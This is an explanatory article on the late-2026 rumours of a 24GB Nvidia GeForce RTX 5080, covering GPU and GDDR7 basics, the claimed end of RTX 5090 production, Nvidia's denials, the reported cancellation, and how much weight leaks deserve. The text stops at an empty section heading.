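# The rumoured 24GB Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 of late 2026

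## The graphics cards, chips and memory involved

The GeForce RTX 5080 is a graphics card for gaming PCs, which Nvidia has sold since January 2025 with 16GB of memory. In October 2026 leakers, who publish unannounced product plans they usually get from unnamed supply-chain contacts, reported that Nvidia had stopped making its top gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090. According to a related rumour in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production*, an RTX 5080 with 24GB would become the new top gaming card. Nvidia's Jeff Fisher soon denied that the company had discontinued the RTX 5090, according to Lilly (2026), in *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?*. On 11 November Lilly (2026), in *Goodbye, 24GB RTX 5080?*, relayed a report that Nvidia had scrapped the 24GB card because its memory cost too much. Nvidia had announced neither the card nor its cancellation.

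### What a graphics card does

A graphics card is a circuit board that plugs into a PC and produces the picture on the screen. Its main chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. A game describes a scene as triangles, surface images and light sources, and the GPU uses these to calculate the colour of every pixel in each frame. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, so at 60 frames a second the GPU must produce nearly 500 million pixel colours each second. The calculations for one pixel depend very little on those for its neighbours, so a GPU can use thousands of small arithmetic units at once, while a PC's main processor has a handful of fast, versatile ones.

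Nvidia calls these units CUDA cores, though each is much smaller than a core in a main processor. On the RTX 50 cards, whose shared design Nvidia calls Blackwell, the cores are grouped in blocks of 128 called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, an independent analysis of the design, treats the SM as the closest equivalent to a main processor's core. The RTX 5090 has 170 SMs, or 21,760 CUDA cores, and the RTX 5080 has 84 SMs, or 10,752 CUDA cores. Each SM also contains a unit for tracing rays of light through a scene and four Tensor Cores, which only multiply and add grids of numbers.

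The GPU keeps the data it is working on in VRAM, memory soldered onto the card for the GPU's own use. In a game, much of it is taken up by textures, the images that give surfaces their colour and grain. In a demonstration described in Nvidia's whitepaper on professional Blackwell cards, the ordinary materials for one lantern and a piece of fabric take 1,110MB, which neural compression reduces to 333MB. When a game needs more VRAM than the card has, some of the data must sit in the PC's main memory and travel over a far slower connection, which usually causes stuttering or blurrier textures. The GPU also has to move data in and out of VRAM fast enough to keep its cores busy. This rate is called memory bandwidth and is measured in gigabytes per second.

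### The RTX 5090 and the RTX 5080 at launch

Nvidia (2025) announced both cards on 6 January 2025 at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, with sales to begin on 30 January. The prices in the table come from that announcement, and the technical figures come from Nvidia's whitepaper on the Blackwell gaming cards. Nvidia's product page, *GeForce RTX 5080*, matches the whitepaper on the smaller card's core count, memory, bus width and power.

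| | GeForce RTX 5090 | GeForce RTX 5080 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | GB202 | GB203 |
| Chip area | 750 mm² | 378 mm² |
| Processing (CUDA) cores | 21,760 | 10,752 |
| VRAM | 32GB GDDR7 | 16GB GDDR7 |
| Memory bus | 512-bit | 256-bit |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 960 GB/s |
| Power | 575 W | 360 W |
| Launch price | $1,999 | $999 |

The RTX 5080 has roughly half the RTX 5090's figure in almost every row of the table, including price, but its power figure is 63% of the larger card's. Nvidia runs the smaller chip somewhat faster, at a rated 2,617 MHz against 2,407 MHz, which slightly narrows the gap in arithmetic speed. Each core can do two operations per clock tick, so the peak rate is twice the number of cores times the clock speed. That gives 104.8 trillion operations a second for the RTX 5090 and 56.3 trillion, or 54% as much, for the RTX 5080. Games do not reach these peak rates. Nvidia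 also advertises much larger figures for AI work, 3,352 trillion operations a second for the RTX 5090 and 1,801 trillion for the RTX 5080. Those figures are for calculations that use very coarse four-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. Without the shortcut, they are half as large.

The memory bus is the set of data lines between the GPU and its memory. The number of lines and the speed of each determine the bandwidth. The RTX 5090 has 512 lines that each carry 28 billion bits a second, for a total of 1,792 gigabytes a second at eight bits to the byte. The RTX 5080 has half as many lines but runs each at 30 billion bits a second, so its bandwidth is slightly more than half that of the RTX 5090.

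A chip's area affects its cost and supply. Factories print chips on round silicon wafers, normally 300 millimetres across. A wafer that size fits at most 94 chips the size of GB202 or 187 the size of GB203, before subtracting the partial chips lost at the edge. A larger chip is also more likely to contain a flaw. Chip designers switch off the damaged part and sell the chip as a lesser model. The full GB202 has 192 SMs, of which the RTX 5090 uses 170. The RTX 5080 uses all 84 SMs on GB203, so Nvidia has no spare cores on that chip to switch on for a better version. GB203 chips with 70 working SMs can go into the cheaper RTX 5070 Ti, which launched at $749 and also has 16GB of memory.

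The launch price is the one Nvidia announces, and the street price is what shops and resellers charge. By late 2026, street prices were far above launch prices. Stockton (2026) reported in *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* at the end of October that the RTX 5080 cost about as much as the RTX 5090 had at launch. Earlier that month, Lilly (2026) reported in *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* that the cheapest RTX 5090 in stock at the American retailer Best Buy cost $8,044.99.

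### Who makes the cards

Nvidia designs its GPUs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on a production process it has adapted for Nvidia. Nvidia sells some finished cards under its own name, called Founders Editions, and supplies GPUs to board partners such as Asus, MSI and Gigabyte, which build and sell their own cards. At the January 2025 launch, Nvidia named eleven of these brands.

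Board partners choose the cooler and the layout of the circuit board, and many sell models that run the GPU a little faster than Nvidia's standard speed, so Nvidia warns buyers that specifications vary by manufacturer. Partners cannot release a new model without Nvidia, because they need its chips, design materials and test kits. In early November, Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5080 24GB Launch Rumor Hits A Major Roadblock*, reported that partners had received neither the materials nor the kits for the 24GB card.

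### One chip, two product lines

GeForce is Nvidia's gaming brand. RTX PRO is its professional brand, for work such as engineering design, film effects and AI, and its cards sell at higher prices. The two brands share chips. The GeForce RTX 5090, RTX PRO 6000 and RTX PRO 5000 are all built on the GB202, a 750-square-millimetre chip with 92.2 billion transistors.

The cards differ in how much of the chip Nvidia leaves switched on and how much memory goes around it. The RTX PRO 6000 has 188 working SMs and therefore 24,064 cores. (Nvidia describes it in one place as using the full GB202, but the specifications in the same whitepaper leave four SMs out.) It also has 128MB of on-chip cache, a small and very fast store beside the cores, compared with 96MB on the RTX 5090. Both cards have a 512-bit bus and 1,792 GB/s of bandwidth. The RTX PRO 6000 has only about a tenth more cores than the RTX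 5090 but three times the VRAM, 96GB against 32GB, and for many buyers the memory is probably the reason to pay for it. The RTX PRO 5000 has 48GB.

The professional cards can also be split into separate GPUs. An RTX PRO 6000 can be split into up to four, each with 24GB of memory and its own share of the cores, cache and bandwidth. This is useful to a company answering many AI requests at once, because without the split, one job that reads a lot of memory slows down all the others on the card.

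The lines share a chip, so a GB202 used in an RTX PRO card can't be used in an RTX 5090. Making more RTX PRO cards doesn't reduce the number of RTX 5090s by quite the same amount, though, because a chip with too many flaws for the RTX PRO 6000 may still be good enough for the RTX 5090.

### Why AI customers want the same chips

Running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which Tensor Cores are designed to do. In games, they run Nvidia's DLSS software, which uses neural networks to sharpen low-resolution images and generate extra frames between those the GPU has drawn. The same hardware can run a chatbot or an image generator if the model fits in VRAM. A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, take two bytes each in FP16, the format in which developers publish most models, so a model with ten billion parameters needs 20GB for those alone. Nvidia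 gives the example of FLUX.dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs. It needs over 23GB in FP16, too much for a 16GB RTX 5080, but less than 10GB in the coarser four-bit format FP4, with what Nvidia describes as almost no loss in quality. Bandwidth also matters because the GPU must read nearly all of a typical small language model's parameters for each fragment of a word it generates. A gaming card with plenty of fast memory is therefore usable for AI, and some people buy one for that purpose. Silva, in *Nvidia rumoured to replace RTX 5080 with new 24GB model*, described buyers in regions under export restrictions fitting modified cards into AI servers, even though Nvidia makes versions that comply with the rules, including the RTX 5090 D V2, a cut-down RTX 5090 for China.

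### GDDR7 memory

All the RTX 50 desktop cards in Nvidia's January 2025 announcement use GDDR7, a memory standard for graphics cards. GDDR6X, the previous type on Nvidia's fastest cards, sent data as four different voltage levels, or two bits per signal. GDDR7 uses three levels. Two consecutive signals have nine possible combinations, enough to encode three bits, so each signal carries one and a half bits. Each signal carries less data than in GDDR6X, but three levels can be spaced further apart than four, so the receiver can distinguish them at higher speeds. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's previous gaming flagship, moved 21 billion bits a second on each memory line, against 28 billion on the RTX 5090. Each GDDR7 chip normally takes 32 lines of the memory bus, so the width of the bus limits how many chips a GPU can address. The chips come in 2GB and 3GB sizes, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5080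 Super rumored with 24GB of memory*. Replacing 2GB chips with 3GB ones increases capacity by half without changing the bus. Nvidia already uses 3GB chips in the laptop RTX 5090, which has 24GB of VRAM and the same 256-bit bus as the desktop RTX 5080. The rumoured card would reach 24GB in the same way.

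## What was reported, denied and withdrawn, October to December 2026

### The factory notice of 10 October

The rumour began on X on 10 October, when the leaker @hongxing2020 posted a supposed factory notice. Tom's Hardware quoted the message and warned that it was unverified, but described @hongxing2020 as someone who tends to have insight into the graphics card market. According to the notice, Nvidia would stop making the 16GB RTX 5080 and all RTX 5090 models, including the D variants for China. From then on, "the highest-end GeForce graphics card will be the RTX 5080 24GB". The message ended by asking readers to spread the word.

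@hongxing2020 did not name the factory. It may have been a plant that assembles cards for a board partner, since such a plant needs early notice of which models to stop building, but that is a guess. The quoted message also includes no reason for the change.

A second leaker, @Zed__Wang, also known as MEGAsizeGPU, backed the claim and gave a reason for it, saying that Nvidia would now use GB202 only in professional and data centre cards. Silva, relaying the same post, listed those cards as the RTX PRO 6000, 5500 and 5000. X encodes the time of posting in each post's number. Going by the numbers of the two posts Silva linked to, @hongxing2020 posted at about 04:44 UTC and @Zed__Wang a little under two and a half hours later. @Zed__Wang may have had a separate contact or may have been building on the first post. News sites combined the two posts almost at once. Lilly, also writing on 10 October,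 described a rumoured plan to end RTX 5090 production and reserve GB202 for companies' AI workstations.

### Which card the 24GB model would replace

Reporters read the notice in different ways. Tom's Hardware described the 24GB card as the rumoured new gaming flagship, and so the successor to the RTX 5090. About two days later, Silva wrote in a headline that Nvidia would replace the RTX 5080 with the card, but also suggested that Nvidia meant it to compensate gamers for losing the RTX 5090. On the German site Hardwareluxx, Niederste-Berg counted the end of the RTX 5090 and the possible 24GB card as two new rumours in *Neue NVIDIA-Gerüchte*. Schilling then presented the new model as the RTX 5090's successor in *GeForce RTX 5080 mit 24 GB*, on the same site.

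The notice supports both readings. The 24GB card would replace the 16GB RTX 5080 under the same name. It would also replace the RTX 5090 as the flagship, but only because Nvidia would have removed the RTX 5090, so it would not need to be faster than the 16GB RTX 5080.

If Nvidia kept selling the RTX 5090, the 24GB card could still replace the 16GB one, but it would only be an RTX 5080 with more memory, and the notice would be wrong about its rank.

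### The RTX 5090 leaves the shops

For a few days the notice seemed to be correct. In mid-October the American computer chain Micro Center marked the RTX 5090 as "Not Carried", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 disappears from Micro Center*. Nvidia then removed the card from its US online store. Olšan treated this as official confirmation that the card was finished in *RIP GeForce RTX 5090*, published on the Czech site Cnews, and wrote that a replacement based on the RTX 5080 could arrive in the first quarter of 2027.

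The word "official" was too strong, because Nvidia had only changed a shop page and had made no statement about production. Wccftech's *Several NVIDIA RTX 50 "Founders Edition" GPUs Are No Longer Listed* (2025) reported that Nvidia's own versions of the RTX 5090 and RTX 5080 had disappeared from its official store in September 2025 without explanation, yet shops were still selling both models more than a year later. The Micro Center listing is slightly better evidence, because a retailer that expects more stock would normally show a card as sold out. But a shop can stop carrying a card that its maker still produces, especially if the maker sends it very few.

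### Nvidia's denial on 16 October

Jeff Fisher, the senior vice president who runs Nvidia's GeForce business, gave the company's answer to reporters in Taipei after the launch party for RTX Spark, another Nvidia product. 羽神翼 (2026) gives a first-hand account in *NVIDIA：GeForce RTX 5090沒有停產，會繼續出貨*, on the Taiwanese site 4Gamers. Fisher said that Nvidia had not stopped making the RTX 5090 and would continue to ship it, which Fisher called very important. Supply was somewhat tight, Fisher added, but Nvidia was doing everything it could to get products to market. Fisher also said that Nvidia would not be where it is today without GeForce, and that the AI market would not exist without CUDA, the Nvidia software that lets programmers use a GPU for general calculation.

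The exact wording of Fisher's remarks is a little uncertain. Fisher presumably spoke English, 4Gamers published the remarks in Chinese, and the English version that Lilly quoted on 19 October was translated back from Chinese by the account Uniko's Hardware. The Chinese verb in the 4Gamers report, 停產, literally means "to stop production". The English version uses "discontinued", which is looser, because a company can keep a product in its range while making none for months. If the Chinese report is faithful, Fisher denied the exact claim in the factory notice.

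Fisher gave no quantities, however, and Nvidia could cut RTX 5090 output by 90% while still making and shipping the card. Fisher did mention that the card's chip has other variants, which acknowledges that it goes into other products, but the 4Gamers report doesn't cover how Nvidia divides the chips between them, or the D variants for China separately.

It also contains no question or answer about the RTX 5080, so Fisher neither confirmed nor denied that a 24GB version was coming or that the 16GB version was about to end. The denial did undercut one part of the notice about the 24GB card, because an RTX 5080 could not be the highest-end GeForce card, whatever its memory, while the RTX 5090 was still in production.

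The press was divided on how far to believe Fisher. Lilly wrote that the statement put the matter to rest. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*, published on 17 October, was much more sceptical and carried a joke about a bridge salesman under the headline. Its reporter, Bruno Ferreira, pointed out that the card was missing from Nvidia's own store and that several retailers had removed it. He added that many sites, including Tom's Hardware, had asked Nvidia for an official comment and received none, so the denial rested on remarks relayed by Taiwanese outlets.

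Those are fair reasons to want a written statement, but Fisher's remarks are still better evidence than the notice. Fisher is a named executive with direct responsibility for the product, and Ferreira found the remarks in at least two outlets, 4Gamers and SJTV, which makes a misquotation less likely. The notice came from an unnamed factory through a leaker. The empty shop pages are consistent with either account, because a card that Nvidia makes in very small numbers disappears from shops much as a discontinued one does.

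### 30 October: a date for the 24GB card

For almost three weeks, rumours had placed the 24GB card in Nvidia's range without giving a firm release date. Then a post at an affiliate of Board Channels, a Chinese forum for the graphics card trade, claimed that Nvidia would replace the 16GB RTX 5080 with a 24GB model, possibly in January 2027. Lilly (2026) reported the claim on 30 October in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 24GB May Replace 16GB Card Right After Christmas*. A January release would coincide with CES, where Nvidia had announced the original cards two years earlier.

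WinFuture's *Nach RTX 5090* (2026) relays a slightly different version from the hardware news site VideoCardz, with a launch between December 2026 and January 2027. Nvidia had supposedly sold all of its own stock of the 16GB card, and the cards still in shops would meet demand for about two more months. Two months from the end of October is the New Year, which fits the launch date. This is weak support, though, because Lilly's article also links the new card to the clearing of 16GB stock, and both accounts probably go back to the same forum post.

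The late-October claim was also narrower than the factory notice. According to Lilly, Nvidia planned to phase out the 16GB RTX 5080 and the RTX 5090 D V2 in China within the next few months. The standard RTX 5090 was no longer among the cards to be phased out, which is consistent with Fisher's denial. It is unclear whether the limit to China also applies to the RTX 5080, because Nvidia made the RTX 5090 D V2 for that market anyway. If it does, the post described a change to the Chinese range, and the January date may never have applied elsewhere.

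### The RTX 5080 leaves Nvidia's store

*Nvidia store quietly pulls the RTX 5080 following RTX 5090 removal* (Liu, 2026) reported that Nvidia's US store also dropped the RTX 5080 later on 30 October. This came about two weeks after the RTX 5090's removal and soon after the forum post, so the two removals were easy to read as steps in a plan to withdraw the RTX 5090, then the 16GB RTX 5080, and replace them with the 24GB card.

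This time Nvidia replied quickly. It said the RTX 5080 was still available but supply was constrained, according to CriticalPixel's *RTX 5080 Vanishes From Nvidia's Store as Prices Hit $2,000* (2026), which credits the games site IGN with the report. Fisher had given much the same answer about the RTX 5090. Nvidia had also responded similarly to an earlier rumour that it had ended production of the RTX 5070 Ti. In a statement to Hardwareluxx, quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA has reportedly ended GeForce RTX 5070 Ti production*, Nvidia promised to "continue to ship all GeForce SKUs", meaning every model in the range. Nvidia did not give a number of cards or address a possible successor in any of these answers, as reported.

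The RTX 5080 had disappeared from both the list of cards and the model filter in Nvidia's online shop, according to 3DM's *英伟达在线商店撤下RTX 5080，美国最低报价逼近2000美元* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Notebookcheck report. The cheaper RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5070 were also out of stock, but Nvidia still listed them. A shortage alone therefore does not quite explain why Nvidia treated the two most expensive cards differently. The article cautions that a removal does not prove that Nvidia has discontinued a card.

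By 1 November, Nvidia's store again listed the Founders Editions of the RTX 5090 and RTX 5080, according to WinFuture, though customers could buy neither. Nvidia would have had little reason to relist the cards if it had just discontinued them. Their return fits better with a shortage or changes to the site, so the removals are poor evidence for the factory notice.

### 2 November: no design kits

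On 2 November Lilly relayed a new report that Nvidia had not given its board partners the design materials or test kits for a 24GB RTX 5080. If so, the partners would have at most about two months to design, test, build and ship cards for sale in January. Lilly called a January launch a long shot.

The missing kits were stronger evidence against the rumoured date than against the card's existence. Lilly later pointed out that Nvidia could still announce a 24GB RTX 5080 at CES and let partners sell it afterwards. Nvidia could also start with a Founders Edition, which does not depend on partners' designs, although Lilly reported no such plan.

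The report is harder to reconcile with the factory notice. On 10 October the factory had supposedly learned that Nvidia was ending both the RTX 5090 and the 16GB RTX 5080, and that the 24GB card would be at the top of the range. More than three weeks later, the companies that would build most of the new cards had apparently received no materials for them. Nvidia may have told its suppliers about the plan well before it was ready to send out materials. But if it had really stopped both existing cards in October, partners would have had only remaining stock to sell above the RTX 5070 Ti for months, which would be an odd way to manage a product change even during a shortage.

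### 11 November: the reported cancellation

On 11 November, Lilly reported a rumour that Nvidia had scrapped the 24GB RTX 5080 because GDDR7 memory had become too expensive, and would continue with the 16GB model. Lilly's article on the January launch had appeared twelve days earlier, and the one on the missing kits nine days earlier.

Other outlets carried the same news with small differences. Schilling, in *Ein Hin und Her* ("A Back and Forth"), reported that the 16GB card would stay and the 24GB one would not come. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super GPU is canned, rumor claims* called the cancelled card the RTX 5080 Super. That name comes from the RTX 50 Super, a long-rumoured higher-memory update of the range that Nvidia never announced. Earlier rumours had also given the RTX 5080 Super 24GB, so the two names almost certainly refer to the same card, and TechRadar was not reporting a second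 cancellation. Lilly wrote only that Nvidia had dropped "at least one" of the models in the rumoured update, which leaves open whether it dropped the others.

Lilly also describes Nvidia as "reactivating" the 16GB card, which implies that Nvidia had stopped making it at some point in the autumn. Only leakers had claimed that. Nvidia said on 30 October that the card was available and in short supply. Production may have paused and restarted, or it may never have stopped.

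By mid-November none of the factory notice's claims stood as @hongxing2020 had posted them:

| Claim in the notice of 10 October | Nvidia's answer | Later leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia stops making every RTX 5090 model | Denied by Fisher on 16 October | Nvidia to phase out the RTX 5090 D V2 in China |
| A 24GB RTX 5080 becomes the top GeForce card | None reported | Launch around January 2027, then cancelled |
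| Nvidia discontinues the 16GB RTX 5080 | Still available on 30 October, in short supply | To be phased out, then kept |

Nvidia had responded to the claims about the two cards it already sold, but only leaks covered the 24GB card. The report of its cancellation therefore has no firmer basis than the reports that it was coming. @hongxing2020 did not retract the notice in any of this coverage. Others reported that the plan had changed. Nvidia may have dropped a real product, but a change of plan would also be a convenient way to end a mistaken rumour.

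A week later the cancellation was still unconfirmed. On 18 November, Nerces (2026) reported in *Tout ça pour ça ! NVIDIA annulerait la GeForce RTX 5080 24 Go* that Nvidia had apparently set aside the "hypothetical" 24GB version and kept the 16GB card, which costs less to produce. Nerces wrote "aurait décidé", a conditional form French journalists use for claims they cannot confirm. Coverage of the card seems to have died down after that, and Nvidia had announced nothing about it by early December.

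## How much weight such leaks carry

Within five weeks in the autumn of 2026, leakers reported that a 24GB RTX 5080 was coming and then that Nvidia had dropped it. Both reports may have been accurate. A leak about an unannounced card usually claims that the company has a plan, that it will carry the plan out, and that it will do so at a certain time. Someone who sees a real planning document in October is right about the plan even if the company abandons it in November. Other people can't distinguish that leak from an invented one, because no card goes on sale in either case.

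The date is the claim most likely to be wrong, since it depends on the other two. Suppose, for illustration, that a leaker has an 80% chance of being right about a plan, companies carry out half of such plans, and half of those products arrive on time. The card would then have a 20% chance (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) of going on sale on the stated date.

Denials need to be read as carefully as leaks. Jeff Fisher's October denial covered only the RTX 5090. Later that month, an unnamed board partner claimed that Nvidia had stopped taking orders for GB202 chips and the 32GB of memory that goes with each one. HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA* (2026) reports that claim alongside a written statement from Nvidia that shipments would continue. It adds that partners had received no formal notice that the card was being discontinued. These accounts could all be true, because Nvidia could refuse new orders while still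 filling old ones.

### Counting sources instead of articles

Two reports are independent if a mistake that would make one wrong would not also make the other wrong. Reports from two reporters who call different board partners are close to independent. A rewrite of another site's article is not independent of the original, because it repeats any errors.

The weight of a report can be measured by how much more likely it would be to appear if the claim were true than if it were false. If a forum post is four times as likely to appear when the plan is real, it moves a reader who starts at even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second, independent report of the same quality multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. Ten articles that only cite the first post leave the odds at about 4 to 1, because news sites would have written them whether or not the post was true. Reporters sometimes ignore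 posts they find implausible, so their coverage adds a little evidence, but far less than ten independent sources would.

TweakPC's *RTX 5090 laut Aussagen eines NVIDIA-Partners vor dem Aus* (2026) repeated the board partner's claim in German, crediting TweakTown, and HardverFokusz.hu repeated it in Hungarian. Schilling's *GeForce RTX 5090* also reported that partners could not order the card and that suppliers expected fewer orders. Nothing in the three articles points to more than one partner. HardverFokusz.hu does mention a cooler supplier that had no orders for the second quarter of 2027. This is closer to a second source, because a cooler maker knows its own orders, though having none five months ahead may not mean much.

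The two leakers behind the original October rumour carry more weight than one source but less than two independent ones. @Zed__Wang added that GB202 would go only into professional and data centre cards, but anyone could have inferred this from the factory notice, because those are the only cards left for the chip if Nvidia stops using it in the RTX 5090 family. Silva also credits the 24GB card to @hongxing2020 alone, so @Zed__Wang may have supported only the claim about the end of the RTX 5090.

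BenchLife, a hardware news site with its own industry contacts, is more likely to be a separate source. According to PlayGround.ru's *NVIDIA может выпустить GeForce RTX 5080 24 ГБ*, BenchLife reported that Nvidia planned to replace the 16GB RTX 5080 with the 24GB card in the first quarter of 2027, and that partners were still waiting for details. The factory notice, as quoted, included neither the date nor the claim about partners, so BenchLife probably got them from someone else. The claim about partners also fits the early November report that they had no design materials.

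Board Channels is harder to count as a single source, because a forum has many members and two posts there may or may not share a contact. The January launch date came from an affiliate of the forum, and the cancellation came from the forum itself. TechRadar took the cancellation from VideoCardz, which took it from Board Channels, so the three count as one report. The forum post was also less definite than the headlines. It claimed that Nvidia had told card makers in China that the launch was off, with no "clear subsequent launch schedule" (in translation). TechRadar read that as a cancellation, but it could also mean a delay with no end date.

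This repetition probably made the card seem more certain than it was. On 31 October, a day after the January date began to circulate, Nerces (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA accélère sur la GeForce RTX 5080 24 Go* that the card's release hardly seemed in doubt any more. The reported cancellation came eleven days later.

Independent sources can make the same mistake because factories, board partners and forum members all learn of new cards from Nvidia, directly or at second hand. If Nvidia circulates a tentative plan, several people can each report it honestly and still be wrong about the launch.

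### The RTX 50 Super rumours of 2025

Signs of a 24GB RTX 5080 are about as old as the card itself. TechPowerUp described two, both from MSI. The box of one MSI RTX 5080 had "24 GB GDDR7" printed on it, and the support list for an MSI motherboard gave the card's memory as 24,576MB (24GB). Nvidia may have first planned the card with 24GB, told its partners, and changed the specification in the months before launch. A printed box is better evidence than an anonymous post, but a single wrong entry in MSI's product data could explain both signs.

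Wccftech's *NVIDIA's RTX 5080 SUPER* (2026) dates the first rumour of a separate, upgraded model to April 2025. The best-known source was kopite7kimi, a leaker on X who concentrates on Nvidia. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Super Leak* lists the leaked specifications as 24GB of GDDR7 on the same 256-bit bus, a memory speed of 32Gbps per pin, power above 400 watts, and a version of the GB203 chip labelled GB203-450-A1. Tom's Hardware noted that kopite7kimi gave no price or release date. The leak therefore described only a plan, and a missed launch doesn't show that it was wrong.

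Anyone could have guessed the 24GB figure without inside knowledge, since the laptop RTX 5090 already had 24GB of memory. The power figure and the chip label were more specific, and some later evidence is consistent with them. TechSpot reported that in 2026 the power supply maker Seasonic added an RTX 5080 Super to its online calculator at 415 watts. Seasonic may have got the number from the industry, or an employee may have copied it from a leak, in which case the listing adds no new evidence.

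A July 2026 report is stronger. TechSpot's *Nvidia may have RTX 5000 Super GPUs ready* relays VideoCardz's claim that a board partner already had one of the Super cards, and that Nvidia had told the partner to hold it back because 3GB memory chips cost too much. If so, the plan was real and had produced working hardware. The article does not make clear which of the three rumoured Super models the partner had. If it was the RTX 5080 Super, the November report that partners had no design materials or test kits for a 24GB RTX 5080 is hard to explain, unless Nvidia had given early samples to very few companies or had since changed the design.

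Leakers did much worse on dates. An early date came from a post on the forums of the Chinese company Baidu, reported by Wccftech and then by Washington (2025) in *RTX 5080 Super/Ti with 24 GB VRAM*. The YouTuber Moore's Law Is Dead gave another. The FPS Review mentioned a possible CES announcement in its article on kopite7kimi's specifications. BenchLife gave two successive dates, the first relayed in Wccftech's *NVIDIA RTX 50 SUPER Series Rumored To Launch* and the second in Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 Super GPUs may launch in early 2027*. MEGAsizeGPU, also known as @Zed__Wang, made a forecast that TechSpot recalled in its July article.

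| When claimed | Source of the claim | Predicted timing | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Baidu forum post | End of 2025 | Missed |
| September 2025 | Moore's Law Is Dead | October 2025 or soon after | Missed |
| 2025 | The FPS Review, on kopite7kimi's leak | CES, January 2026 | Missed |
| Before CES 2026 | BenchLife | March to May 2026 | Missed |
| June 2026 | MEGAsizeGPU | During 2026 | No launch, under four weeks left |
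| 2026 | BenchLife | CES, January 2027 | Not yet due |

When BenchLife first gave a launch window, it also warned that partners had heard nothing about a launch, and the warning proved more useful than the window.

The closest precedent for the factory notice is the Moore's Law Is Dead claim, reported in TweakTown's *NVIDIA to EOL the RTX 5080, RTX 5070 Ti in October*, that Nvidia would withdraw the 16GB RTX 5080 and RTX 5070 Ti in October 2025 and replace them with 24GB Super versions. PCGamesN's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 and 5070 Super GPUs* recounts that Wccftech then asked several card makers, who had no news of such a launch, and called the rumours of an early release false. Wccftech was right. TweakTown's running list of the rumours, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 SUPER Hub*, dates the leak to 3 September and a reported delay to 2026 to 11 September. The launch rumour of late October 2026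 lasted about as long before leakers reported a change of plan.

Leakers got some things right in 2025. Washington's article also described a weaker 24GB replacement for the RTX 5090 D, a 32GB card made for China. Nvidia later sold such a card, the RTX 5090 D V2.

Hardware sites often vouch for leakers in general terms. Tom's Hardware credits kopite7kimi with a solid record on Nvidia, and TechSpot makes a similar remark about MEGAsizeGPU, but neither article counts how many of their leaks were right or wrong. Leakers probably earn good reputations mostly from specifications they leak shortly before a launch, when factories are already building the cards. Such a record doesn't help much in predicting whether Nvidia will approve a card during a memory shortage.

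### Reports that cards had ended

In November 2025 several reports claimed that Nvidia was discontinuing the RTX 5090. Nvidia told Mujtaba that all RTX 50 cards were available, and Mujtaba wrote in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 GPU Production Remains Normal* that the company had confirmed normal production of the RTX 5090. Mujtaba also recalled a similar round of false reports a few months earlier. The card's average American price was then close to $3,000, down from $3,500 some months before. Mujtaba suggested that shops had run short because of high demand and mistaken the shortage for a production cut. The reports were wrong, since Nvidia kept selling the card through at least most of 2026.

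The next rumour came in January 2026, when TweakTown relayed a report that production of the RTX 5070 Ti had ended and that Nvidia planned to phase out the 16GB version of the cheaper RTX 5060 Ti and concentrate on the 8GB one. Nvidia repeated its promise to keep shipping every GeForce model and said it was working with its suppliers to get as much memory as possible. That left open whether it was still making the RTX 5070 Ti, but its store still listed the card at the end of October, nine months later, so the card had not left the range. The shortage behind the rumour was real, with most RTX 5070 Ti cards at the American retailer Newegg costing over $1,000 at the time of the report, well above the launch price.

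A few weeks later the technology news site The Information reported that Nvidia had cut production of the existing RTX 50 cards and cancelled the Super update. Thomas (2026), in *The Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 Super Is Probably Dead, Thanks to AI*, relayed this on 5 February via the site Insider Gaming and asked Nvidia for comment. Nvidia acknowledged that "memory supply is constrained" and repeated that it continued to ship all GeForce models. That had been a fair answer in January to the rumour about the RTX 5070 Ti, which was on sale, but it didn't address the report about the Super cards, which Nvidia had never shipped. Thomas, too, wrote that the reply didn't sound like a denial.

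The Information's report has held up better than any of the launch dates. BenchLife's window of March to May was still open when the report appeared, and no Super card launched in that period or in the months that followed. It is less clear that Nvidia had cancelled the range for good, because outsiders can't distinguish a cancellation from a delay unless the cards launch. Wccftech's timeline, updated on the same day as Thomas's article, lists the RTX 5080 Super as delayed, and the July report from VideoCardz described the cards as on hold.

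### What this record supports about the October claims

Reports that an RTX 50 card was being discontinued had been wrong at least three times in just over a year before the factory notice. Even without Fisher's denial, that is a good reason to doubt that Nvidia had permanently stopped making the RTX 5090. But street prices were far higher in October 2026 than during the earlier false alarms, and at least one partner reportedly could not order the chip. @hongxing2020 and @Zed__Wang were probably right that Nvidia was making far fewer RTX 5090s available to gamers, but went too far in reporting a complete stop.

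Nvidia probably did plan an RTX 5080 with 24GB at some point. The kopite7kimi leak, the reported sample at a board partner and BenchLife's contacts are not fully independent, but they are unlikely to all be wrong. This evidence doesn't support the notice's claim that the card would lead the GeForce range. In the 2025 rumours, it was an improved RTX 5080 that ranked below the RTX 5090, which stayed on sale.

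The January launch date deserved little confidence even before the report about missing design materials, because so many earlier dates had passed without a launch. Those missed dates also make the cancellation more believable than its single forum source would on its own. The reason given for the cancellation, the price of GDDR7, adds little support because VideoCardz had published much the same explanation in July, and someone guessing in November would have chosen it too.

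## How an RTX 5080 would reach 24GB

According to Silva's account of the October rumour, Nvidia would build the card with 3GB GDDR7 modules. This detail adds almost nothing to the evidence for the card, because anyone could have worked it out from the published design of GB203. A GPU's memory bus width and the sizes of memory chip on sale allow only a few capacities, and 3GB chips are the practical way to reach 24GB on GB203.

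### Counting the memory chips

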